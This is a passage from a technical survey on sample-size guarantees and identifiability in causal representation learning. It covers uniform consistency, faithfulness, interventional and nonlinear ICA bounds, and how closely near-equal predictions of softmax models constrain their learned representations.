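Buchholz and Schölkopf, and Li and colleagues, derive their error bounds as if the analyst knew the distribution of the observations exactly. But the analyst only has a sample, and an identifiability theorem can't be used to work out how large it must be, because the theorem doesn't involve the number of observations. Under a finite-sample guarantee, an estimate from $n$ observations is within an error $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$.

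### One sample size for every model

Wei, Jha and Page, in *PAC-Causal Learnability*, define such a guarantee for causal quantities in general. Let $\mathcal M$ be a class of models, $\phi(m)$ the quantity of interest in model $m$, $\hat\phi_n$ its estimate from $n$ observations, and $\rho$ a distance. The guarantee holds at sample size $n$ if

$$\sup_{m \in \mathcal M} P_m\big(\rho(\hat\phi_n, \phi(m)) > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta.$$

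They call a problem learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some finite $n$ achieves this. The definition would apply to a representation only if $\rho$ were unaffected by the allowed ambiguity.

Because of the supremum, this requires uniform consistency, which means that one sample size works for every model in the class. Pointwise consistency requires only that the error probability goes to zero for each fixed model, so the necessary sample size may have no upper limit across the class. Since the analyst doesn't know which model is true, they can't use pointwise consistency to tell whether they have enough data.

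Wei and colleagues illustrate the gap with an instrumental variable $Z$, which affects a treatment $X$ and influences the outcome $Y$ only through $X$. If a unit of $Z$ shifts $X$ by $\pi$, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)/\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X)$ for every nonzero $\pi$, so the effect is identifiable however weak the instrument is. But if $Z$ and the unobserved influences on $Y$ have unit variance, estimating the effect to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 observations at $\pi = 0.5$, 150,000 at $\pi = 0.05$, and 15 million at $\pi = 0.005$. If the class allows every nonzero $\pi$, no single sample size gives this precision for every model in it.

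The general version uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $S(\varepsilon)$ be the infimum of this distance between the observed distributions of two models whose targets differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Wei and colleagues prove that every method needs at least on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/S(2\varepsilon)$ observations, and that no finite number suffices if $S(2\varepsilon) = 0$. For the piecewise linear mixing functions of Kivva and colleagues, $S$ is zero for small $\varepsilon$ even though the class is identifiable. This happens because the number of pieces is unlimited, so badly wrong models can have densities arbitrarily close to the true one.

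Their sufficient sample size is larger. It adds a term to $\log(1/\delta)$ for how many different targets the data must distinguish, and it also requires accurate estimates of any auxiliary quantities. The added term is small for a single effect but may be large when the target is a whole function, such as an encoder.

### Near-violations of faithfulness

Faithfulness, which von Kügelgen and colleagues assume for the latent graph, rules out conditional independences that the graph does not imply, but it allows dependences that are nearly zero. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) showed in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* how much these near-zero dependences matter even when every variable is observed. As Spirtes and Zhang (2014) state the result in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, pointwise consistent estimators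 exist for the set of graphs that imply the same independences, but uniformly consistent ones do not.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, explain the difficulty with three variables:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = a_{12}X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = a_{13}X_1 + a_{23}X_2 + \varepsilon_3,$$

where the noises are independent standard normals. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$, so a direct effect can cancel an indirect one. Let $a_{12} = a_{23} = 0.5$, which makes the indirect effect 0.25. The table shows how many observations a standard test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting that $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated.

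| Direct effect $a_{13}$ | Correlation of $X_1$ and $X_3$ | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.045 | 3,900 |
| −0.24 | 0.0089 | 98,000 |
| −0.249 | 0.00089 | 9.8 million |

None of the three effects is weak, and faithfulness holds in every row. But an analyst who misses the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$ gets the causal direction wrong. If the two variables look independent by themselves but dependent given $X_2$, the standard conclusion is that both cause $X_2$, when in fact $X_2$ causes $X_3$.

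The obvious remedy is to assume that near-cancellations don't occur. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, assume that every correlation or partial correlation exceeds a fixed $\lambda$ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. They prove that, under this assumption, there are uniformly consistent tests of the graph structure for linear Gaussian models.

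Uhler and colleagues ask how often this stronger assumption holds. They draw every coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. In a tree with $m$ variables, where only one path connects any two of them and nothing can cancel, weak arrows alone violate the assumption in a share of at least

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{m-1}$$

of all cases. The relevant $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If we take it to be exactly $1/\sqrt n$, a tree of ten variables fails at least 61% of the time with 100 observations and 9% with 10,000. A tree of 100 variables still fails at least 63% of the time with 10,000. For graphs with many cycles, their bounds are far higher, but the proofs treat the overlaps between curved surfaces as if the surfaces were flat coordinate planes, without justifying this step.

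Zhang and Spirtes also study a milder assumption. It allows arbitrarily weak arrows but requires that a small partial correlation imply a small direct effect. Under this assumption, uniformly consistent tests of a causal effect can still exist if they are allowed to return "no conclusion". In their main example, a test that always returned a definite result could not be uniformly consistent. An assessor should therefore be wary of a method that returns a complete graph from every dataset.

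### The first sample sizes for interventional methods

*Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) gave the first finite-sample analysis for latent factors under interventions. The observations $x$ are a noise-free linear mixture of the latent factors $z$, so $x = Gz$, where $G$ has full column rank. The causal mechanisms can have any smooth form. The analyst has $n$ observations from an environment without interventions and $n$ from each of $d$ environments with one. Each intervention changes the mechanism of a single factor, but the analyst doesn't know which. Together, the interventions cover all $d$ factors.

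The method compares scores, which are gradients of log-densities. When we subtract the latent score in an environment that targets $z_i$ from the one in the unperturbed environment, the terms for all other mechanisms cancel, so the difference is zero except in the entries for $z_i$ and its parents. Linear mixing multiplies this difference by the transpose of the pseudoinverse $G^\dagger$, which gives the observed score difference. Averaging the outer product of the observed difference with itself gives a matrix $R_i$ whose columns lie in the span of the rows of $G^\dagger$ for $z_i$ and its parents.

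Acartürk and colleagues also assume that the score entry for a parent is never a constant multiple of the entry for the target. This excludes some ordinary interventions. If $z_2 = z_1 + \varepsilon_2$ with Gaussian noise, and the intervention changes only the noise variance, the two entries are always equal and opposite. An intervention that cuts the arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$ satisfies the assumption.

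The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find a causal order. Add up the matrices of all environments except one. If the sum loses a rank, the omitted target has no children, so set it aside and repeat with the rest.
2. Find the graph. To decide whether one factor is an ancestor of another, drop the environments that target the first factor and its known descendants, and check whether the remaining matrices still cover its direction.
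3. Recover the factors. Take a unit vector $v$ from the column space of each $R_i$. Then $v^\top x$ is a combination of $z_i$ and its parents.

Estimated matrices nearly always have full rank, so the algorithm counts only eigenvalues above a threshold. The threshold must be below $\eta^*$, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of any sum of the true matrices.

The graph and the factors have separate guarantees. With a kernel-based estimator of the scores, the following numbers of observations per environment suffice:

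$$n_{\text{graph}} = O\Big(\big(d \log\tfrac{d}{\delta}\big)^4\Big), \qquad n_{\text{factors}} = O\Big(\big(\tfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon} \log\tfrac{d}{\delta}\big)^4\Big).$$

The first guarantee covers which factors are ancestors of which, but not the individual arrows. It contains no $\varepsilon$ because ranks are whole numbers, so the answer is exactly right once the estimates are good enough to count correctly. The second covers each factor up to mixing with its parents. (One displayed formula in the paper counts $\varepsilon$ twice, but the theorem behind it and the abstract give the fourth power.)

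An error of order $n^{-1/4}$ shrinks slowly as the sample size $n$ grows. Halving it takes $2^4 = 16$ times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much. Raising the confidence level takes less additional data. With five factors, going from 95% to 99% multiplies the requirement by about 2.4.

Weak interventions increase the sufficient sample size much more, because the bound is proportional to $(1/\eta^*)^4$ and $\eta^*$ depends on the square of the score difference. Suppose one intervention doubles the variance of a Gaussian factor without parents. If it raised the variance by only a third instead, the score difference would be half as large and its eigenvalue a quarter as large. If that eigenvalue sets $\eta^*$ in both cases, the sufficient sample size rises by a factor of $4^4 = 256$.

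In their simulations, Acartürk and colleagues found that $\eta^*$, a minimum over all $2^d$ subsets of the environments, shrinks exponentially with the number of factors. The polynomial dependence on $d$ in the formulas is therefore misleading. The simulations used 3, 5 and 10 factors and roughly 300 to 100,000 observations per environment, and the graph estimates were very sensitive to errors in the ranks. The simulations don't test the $n^{-1/4}$ rate itself, because all factors were Gaussian and the scores came from an estimated inverse covariance matrix, which converges faster than the kernel estimator. The theorems give only sufficient numbers of observations, so a user may need fewer.

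### Fewer environments and a faster rate

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, March 2026) keeps the linear noise-free mixing, now written $x = Bz$ with $p$ measurements, and also assumes a linear causal model. In return, each environment may intervene on many unknown factors at once, and about $\log d$ environments are enough. The method does not need faithfulness.

For every pair of factors, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six environments can achieve this for 20 factors if each factor is intervened on in a different set of three environments, since there are exactly 20 such sets. Single-node interventions would require 20 environments. Each environment, including the unperturbed one, has two datasets with different noise levels, so the six-environment design uses 14 datasets in total.

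An intervention must also remove all of a factor's variation, which makes it a hard intervention. The observations from an environment then lie in the span of the columns of $B$ that belong to the untouched factors. The estimator relies on this:

1. For each set of environments, estimate the dimension of the subspace that they share. These dimensions reveal which factors each environment targeted.
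2. For each factor, intersect the subspaces of all environments that left it alone. Only its own column of $B$ lies in all of them.
3. Invert the estimated $B$ to obtain the factors. Then solve $\Sigma_1 t = \lambda \Sigma_2 t$, where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the factors' covariance matrices in the two unperturbed datasets. The solutions $t$ are the columns of $I - A$ up to scale, where $A$ contains the causal coefficients, so entries above a threshold mark the arrows.

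Let $r$ be the largest number of factors that an intervention leaves alone, and let $D$ range over positive diagonal matrices. If the problem is well conditioned, then with probability at least $1 - 1/(pn)$,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\inf_D \|\hat B - BD\|_F \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}},$$

and the graph is exactly right if the weakest arrow satisfies

$$a_{\min} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{d^2\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

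Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error now takes 4 times the data, as does halving the strength of the weakest arrow the method can detect. Cancelling paths are not a problem, because the method estimates each arrow directly, but for any fixed sample size some arrows are still too weak to detect. The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the bound omits an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, then 20 factors, 1,000 measurements and a weakest arrow of 0.1 would require about 820,000 observations in total.

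The full theorems require much more data when $B$ is nearly singular. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $B$. For two columns of equal length, $\kappa$ is 1 at a right angle, 3.7 at 30 degrees and 11.4 at 10 degrees. The error bound for $B$ contains the factor $\kappa^2$ and the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the observed covariances. The bound for the graph contains $\kappa^2$ and the cube of that eigenvalue ratio. If the latent factors are well conditioned, the eigenvalue ratio grows like $\kappa^2$. This gives the following requirements.

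| Goal | Sufficient $n$ grows like | Doubling $\kappa$ multiplies $n$ by |
|---|---|---|
| Find the intervention targets | $\kappa^{10}$ | 1,024 |
| Keep the same error in $B$ | $\kappa^8$ | 256 |
| Detect the same weakest arrow | $\kappa^{16}$ | 65,536 |

These numbers are probably far too pessimistic for data that follow the model. Without measurement noise, the observations from an environment with $r$ untouched factors lie exactly in an $r$-dimensional subspace, and $r$ linearly independent observations determine it. Steps 1 and 2 then have no sampling error. In practice, the error in $B$ would come from noisy instruments and incomplete knockouts, which the theorems don't cover.

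Step 3 does have sampling error, and the stated rate leaves out one source of it. Each factor has a ratio of noise variances between the two unperturbed datasets, and the theorem requires only that these ratios differ between factors. If two ratios are nearly equal, the corresponding solutions $t$ are unstable and can suggest arrows that don't exist. With $n$ observations in each dataset, the sampling error in comparing the ratios of two independent Gaussian factors is about $2.8/\sqrt n$. This is as large as a difference between the ratios of about 10% at $n = 800$ and about 1% at $n = 80{,}000$. The main text reports no simulations showing how the estimator behaves in such cases.

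### Nonlinear mixing

Acartürk and colleagues leave to future work the sample sizes needed for causally related factors under general nonlinear mixing. Identifiability papers commonly do not address sample size. Ng and colleagues, for example, mark the item on complexity and sample size in a publication checklist "Not Applicable" because their paper is about identifiability.

More is known about nonlinear ICA, where the factors are independent given an observed label $u$. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, study a method that trains a network to distinguish real pairs of observation and label from pairs with a shuffled label. They measure the remaining entanglement by $\gamma_{jk}$, the vector of mixed second derivatives of the true factors with respect to learned coordinates $j$ and $k$. Leaving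 out several constants, their bound is

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\gamma_{jk}\|^2 \lesssim \frac{1}{\sigma_*^2}\left(\mathfrak R_n + \nu + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\mathfrak R_n$ measures the complexity of the network and shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, while $\nu$ is the error that remains because even the best network of the chosen size cannot represent the solution exactly. The number $\sigma_*$ measures how much the factors' distributions vary with the label.

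If $\nu$ is negligible, the squared measure shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so the measure shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes 256 times as much data. Otherwise, the bound levels off no matter how much data one collects. Halving $\sigma_*$ quadruples the bound, and offsetting that also takes 256 times as much data. The omitted constants also grow exponentially with a bound on the network's output, so the inequality is hardly usable for planning.

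The measure can also miss mixing between factors. If the true factors are $\hat z_1 + \hat z_2$ and $\hat z_1 - \hat z_2$, all mixed second derivatives are zero even though each learned coordinate mixes both factors. The proof also controls products of first derivatives, which would detect this mixing.

Lyu and Fu's experiments support the trade-off between $\mathfrak R_n$ and $\nu$. With two factors and 5,000 or 10,000 observations, recovery improved as the hidden layers grew from 4 to 64 units and then declined. In a second experiment, the decline began at 128 units with 5,000 observations and at 256 with 10,000.

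*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) states a much better result for the same kind of method. It claims that a sample size proportional to $(d + \log(1/\delta))/(\varepsilon^2\Delta)$ is necessary and sufficient, where $\varepsilon$ is 1 − MCC and $\Delta$ measures how much the labels change the factors. The argument for necessity depends on learning the sign of each factor's shift, but MCC ignores signs because it uses absolute correlations.

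Jiang's own experiments don't show the predicted decline in error either. In the best of 15 training configurations, the error was proportional to $n^{-0.0014}$, while the theory predicts $n^{-0.5}$. Going from 500 to 10,000 observations should have cut the error by a factor of 4.5, but at that exponent it falls by 0.4%. The paper also recommends about 5,000 observations for an error of 0.10 with ten factors and $\Delta = 1$, but in another experiment with these settings, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65. Jiang attributes the discrepancy to imperfect training, which is plausible, but the formula is still no basis for choosing a sample size.

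### Checking by subsampling

Since the constants in these bounds are unknown, an assessor has to estimate the learning curve from the data at hand. Jiang suggests training at several sample sizes and fitting the constant, but this requires the true factors. On real data, one can measure disagreement between fits instead:

1. Draw two subsamples that share no observations, with the same number from each environment as in the other. If the data come in clusters, such as several records per patient, keep each cluster together.
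2. Train the same model on both, with the same settings and number of training steps.
3. Apply both encoders to the same large held-out set, align the two representations up to the allowed ambiguity, and compute their root-mean-square difference.
4. Repeat with new subsamples and random seeds, then with larger subsamples, up to half of the data.

Suppose the difference between the fits is 0.20 standard deviations with 2,500 observations, 0.14 with 5,000 and 0.10 with 10,000. It falls like $n^{-1/2}$, so reaching 0.05 should take about 40,000 observations. If the differences at those sample sizes are instead 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14, they fall like $n^{-1/4}$, and reaching 0.05 would take about 640,000. If the assessor uses 1 − MCC between the fits, it should fall faster with $n$, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small.

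If a curve levels off well above zero, more data alone won't help, perhaps because training ends at different solutions. If it approaches zero, the estimate has settled, but possibly on a wrong representation.

An estimated graph can look stable long before the data are sufficient. In the three-variable example with a direct effect of −0.24, about 94% of 1,000-observation samples fail to show a correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$, so nearly all subsamples give the same graph, in which $X_3$ wrongly causes $X_2$. It is safer to look at the estimated correlation itself. At 1,000 observations, its 95% interval extends about 0.06 in each direction, which is much too wide to distinguish the true value of 0.009 from zero.

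## Allowing for training that stops short of the optimum

Even with unlimited data, training usually stops at a model that only nearly fits the distribution. Whether models that fit nearly equally well also have nearly equal representations is best understood for models that end in a softmax, as most classifiers and language models do. A softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. The results concern only statistical identifiability, the agreement between training runs.

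### When two models make identical predictions

An encoder $g$ maps the input $x$, such as an image or the text so far, to a vector of $M$ numbers. Each possible output $y$ has its own learned output vector $w_y$ of the same length. In a classifier the outputs are classes, and in a language model they are tokens (words or parts of words). The scores $g(x)^\top w_y$ are called logits, and the probabilities are

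$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(g(x)^\top w_y\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(g(x)^\top w_{y'}\big)}.$$

Roeder and colleagues proved the basic theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). If two such models have the same $M$ and assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, then $g(x) = A\,g'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$, provided a diversity condition holds. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states this condition in terms of a reference output $y_0$ and a reference input $x_0$. There must be $M$ outputs $y$ for which the differences $w_y - w_{y_0}$ are linearly independent, and $M$ inputs $x$ for which the differences $g(x) - g(x_0)$ are linearly independent.

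The proof is short. Take logarithms and subtract the equation for $y_0$ from the one for $y$. The normalising sum cancels, which leaves

$$(w_y - w_{y_0})^\top g(x) = (w'_y - w'_{y_0})^\top g'(x).$$

The matrix $W$ has $M$ independent differences as its columns, and $W'$ has the corresponding differences from the second model. Then $W^\top g(x) = W'^\top g'(x)$, and since $W$ is invertible, $g(x) = A g'(x)$ with $A = W^{-\top}W'^\top$. The condition on the inputs ensures that $A$ is invertible too.

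*All or None* (2024) gives an example in which diversity fails. Three outputs have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their first entries are equal, so the first coordinate of the encoder adds the same amount to every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. Adding a rapidly oscillating wave to that coordinate therefore changes no prediction. Diversity also fails in a ten-class image classifier whose last layer has 512 numbers, because ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences. Language models, by contrast, usually have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens. Nelson and colleagues suggest treating diversity as a condition on the model rather than on the data, so an assessor can check it directly by computing the rank of both sets of differences.

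### Nearly identical predictions from unrelated representations

The usual measure of how far apart two models' predictions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p') = \mathbb E_x \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}.$$

If $p$ is the true distribution, the KL divergence is the amount by which the second model's expected cross-entropy loss exceeds the minimum. A theorem that tolerated imperfect training would have to show that a small KL divergence implies nearly linearly related encoders. Nielsen and colleagues disprove this implication by constructing pairs of models whose KL divergence can be made arbitrarily small while their encoders stay fixed and no linear map relates them.

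Four classes in the plane are enough to show how this works. Let the output vectors of A, B, C and D have length $\rho$ and point east, north, west and south. The encoder maps every image to the unit vector in the direction of its class. The second model is the same except that B and C have swapped places, in both their output vectors and their images' encodings. Given an image of class A, the two models agree on the probabilities of A and D. They disagree only about B and C: the first model considers B less unlikely than C, and the second the reverse. For every image the KL divergence is

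$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}},$$

which is 0.13 at $\rho = 3$ and 0.0005 at $\rho = 10$. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident, so the classes on which they disagree carry less and less probability.

No matrix converts one encoder into the other. A and C point in opposite directions in the first model, and any matrix would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in the second. Canonical correlation analysis can measure this mismatch. It finds the pair of linear combinations, one from each representation's coordinates, that correlate most strongly with each other, then the most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The mean of these correlations is 1 if the representations are linear functions of each other. If the four classes are equally common, the correlations here are 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.5 for every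 $\rho$.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more thorough permutation, also in two dimensions, with these results:

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is compatible with the exact theorem because both models change as the vectors lengthen. If one model stays fixed and there are finitely many inputs, any second model close enough to it in KL divergence must have an encoder nearly linearly related to the first model's. But the required closeness depends on the fixed model's smallest probabilities, so no single tolerance works for every model, just as no single sample size is large enough for every weak instrument.

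As a corollary, if every input in the data has only one correct label, two models can both bring the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have unrelated representations. Text is different because many passages have several plausible continuations, and the data constrain their relative probabilities. However, most of the vocabulary is very unlikely after any given passage, and Nielsen and colleagues expect this to allow the same kind of disagreement between representations.

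### Retrained image classifiers

To see whether anything like this happens in ordinary training, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a standard network, ResNet18, with its representation reduced to two dimensions. Images of each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters varied between runs. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

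Cats were next to dogs, and automobiles next to trucks, in all ten runs. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five runs, and frogs were between them in four others. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating very similar classes would hurt performance, while other classes have several equally good positions.

The experiment shows that similar losses do not imply similar representations, but it does not test the theorem about small KL divergence. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, more than in the first row of the table above. The runs were also not close to the optimum, since uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. Two models can have the same average loss and make their errors on different images.

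### A distance that does control the representation

KL divergence gives unlikely outputs little weight, although their logits depend on the encoder just as much as those of likely ones. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance from the logarithms of the probabilities. For each output, let

$$s_y(p) = \mathrm{sd}_x\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y_0\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation over inputs. This measures how much the model's log-odds for $y$ against the reference output vary. The main term of the distance is

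$$t_1 = \max_{y}\ \max_{v\in\{y,\,y_0\}}\ \mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(v\mid x)}{s_y(p)} - \frac{\log p'(v\mid x)}{s_y(p')}\right].$$

In words, it scales each model's log-probabilities by their natural spread, subtracts one model's from the other's, and reports how much the difference varies across inputs for the worst output. A second term, $t_2$, exchanges the roles of inputs and outputs. Two more terms compare the spreads themselves, and a small weight $\lambda$ multiplies them. The log-likelihood variance distance is the largest of the four:

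$$d_{\mathrm{LLV}} = \max\{t_1,\ t_2,\ \lambda t_3,\ \lambda t_4\}.$$

In the simulation with permuted classes, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost ten-thousandfold. In the four-class example, the distance is 0.63 at every length in the table, with the most favourable choice of reference output.

The theorem states that if $d_{\mathrm{LLV}} \le \varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$. To compute the dissimilarity, one multiplies each encoder by its own $W^\top$, rescales every coordinate to unit variance, and subtracts the average covariance along the best-matching directions from 1. The output vectors get the same treatment, and the bound covers both. The factor $2M$ arises because the error in each of the $M$ coordinates has a standard deviation of at most $2\varepsilon$, one $\varepsilon$ for the output and one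 for the reference. The proof adds the $M$ variances, multiplies the sum by another $M$, and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{M\cdot M\cdot 4\varepsilon^2} = 2M\varepsilon.$$

The dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon < 1/(2M)$. This threshold is 0.25 for $M = 2$ and about 0.00012 for $M = 4096$, a plausible size for a language model. At $M = 4096$, the scaled log-probabilities of the two models would have to agree to within roughly a hundredth of a percent of their spread for every token in the vocabulary except one. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which gives a bound of 6.2.

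The bound is probably far from tight. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to one model's encodings until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, although the theorem allowed values up to 1. A large distance is therefore not evidence that two representations differ.

They also tested whether wider networks are more similar to one another. The inputs were points in the plane, and the labels depended on the angle, with opposite slices sharing a label. For each of five widths from 16 to 256 neurons, they trained 20 networks with two-dimensional representations and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. With 4 and 6 classes, the average distance between networks, its spread and the dissimilarity of the representations all decreased as width increased. The trend was similar with 10 and 18 classes, but few of the narrow networks were accurate enough to include. Wider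 networks may be more similar because they fit better or because training tends to find particular solutions, and the accuracy threshold does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Comparing logits

A simpler distance works as well. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each model's logits so that they sum to zero for every input, which doesn't affect the probabilities, and average the squared difference between the resulting vectors $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$:

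$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb E_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

They prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M\mu_M},$$

where $\mu_M$ is the $M$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. It measures how much the logits vary in the weakest direction that the encoder uses. If $M = 10$, $\mu_M = 4$ and $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = 0.4$, the mean correlation is at least 0.99. With the same logit distance and $\mu_M = 0.01$, the bound is negative and says nothing. In the four-class example $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = 2\rho^2$ and $\mu_M = \rho^2$, so the bound is 0 for every $\rho$, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5.

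KL divergence controls the logit distance only if no probability is too small. If both models give every output a probability of at least $\tau < 1/3$, then

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 230,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ cannot be improved much, so a sharper proof would not make the guarantee useful.

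They demonstrated the consequences with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The teachers classified synthetic pictures of birds into 33 classes, and a linear classifier could predict attributes such as crest colour from the teachers' ten-dimensional representations. One group of students minimised the KL divergence to the teacher, and two other groups minimised a difference in logits.

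| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing an attribute at random would give an accuracy of about 0.03. The KL students thus matched the teacher on the classes but lost nearly everything else that a linear classifier could recover. However, the students trained on logits reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. The KL students were therefore not close to the optimum of their own objective, so the lost information cannot be explained purely by differences between near-optimal models.

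The logits of very unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, which a student trained to match logits would also reproduce.

Other recent results specify what near-equal predictions do determine. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, bounds the distance $d$ between the correct subspace of logit vectors and the subspace that a model's output vectors can produce. Under technical conditions, a model of the same rank has an excess loss of at least $c\,d^2$, so $d \le \sqrt{\text{excess loss}/c}$. The constant $c$ depends on the true distribution and can be tiny. In the four-class example at $\rho = 10$, it could be at most about 0.0005, because a swap that moves the subspace by a distance of 1 raises the loss by no more than that. Picozzi also tilted the subspace in four language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,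 re-optimised the other parameters, and found that the loss grew in proportion to $d^2$. This tests the neighbourhood of one solution and would not detect a permuted solution farther away.

Hidden layers are less constrained. Picozzi notes that applying any invertible matrix to a hidden layer and undoing it in the next step leaves every prediction unchanged. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) avoid this problem by studying derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which don't depend on hidden coordinates. They prove that if two sufficiently smooth models have nearly the same next-token distributions, the statistics of these derivatives must also be similar. Among models with the same tokenizer, the strength of each input token's influence on the output was more similar in pairs with closer logits.

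### Rare inputs

Logit distance gives unlikely outputs their full weight, but like KL divergence it averages over inputs, so behaviour on rare inputs remains almost unconstrained. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) proves this for in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The proof starts from a distribution that has this ability and swaps the probabilities of the best and second-best answers after long prompts of examples. Such prompts are so rare that the KL divergence between the original and altered distributions can be arbitrarily small. For instance, swapping probabilities of 90% and 5% gives a KL divergence of about 2.5 on each affected prompt. If one text in a billion contains such a prompt, the average rises by only 0.0000000025.

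Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which never occur in the training distribution because an "a" follows a "b". The model completed 43.7% of them so that the numbers of a's and b's still matched. They gave two other models additional training that encouraged or discouraged such completions. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely on these prompts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to the transformer's inductive bias, since the loss does not depend on how a model completes these prompts.

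An assessor who wants to rely on a representation in unusual situations therefore has to test it in those situations. A low average loss, or even a low average logit distance, is not enough.

### Three failures and how to measure them

Training can fail to deliver what a theorem promises in three ways, which need different checks.

In one case, the optimiser gets stuck at a poor solution. The theorem then does not apply, because the model does not fit. The shortfall is measured by the excess loss over the best achievable loss, which is known in simulations but not on real data. An assessor can bound the excess loss from below by comparing the run with the best of many restarts, longer runs, larger networks and other training objectives. Other objectives are included because, in the distillation experiment, training students on logits showed that the KL students could have done better. Even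 if none of these finds a lower loss, a better solution may still exist. In a simulation, one can also start training at the true solution and compare the final loss with that of ordinary runs.

Alternatively, the loss is close to the minimum but the representation is not close to the one the exact theorem describes. More training on the same objective may not help, because little loss is left to remove. The assessor should compare at least two good runs on the same held-out inputs and report their KL divergence, their logit distance relative to $M\mu_M$, and their mean canonical correlation. Comparing only their losses is not enough, as the CIFAR-10 runs showed. If the KL divergence is small but the correlation is low, the data do not constrain the representation enough at the achieved accuracy.

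The remaining failure comes from the objective. Identifiability theorems for latent-variable models usually assume maximum likelihood, but a variational autoencoder maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

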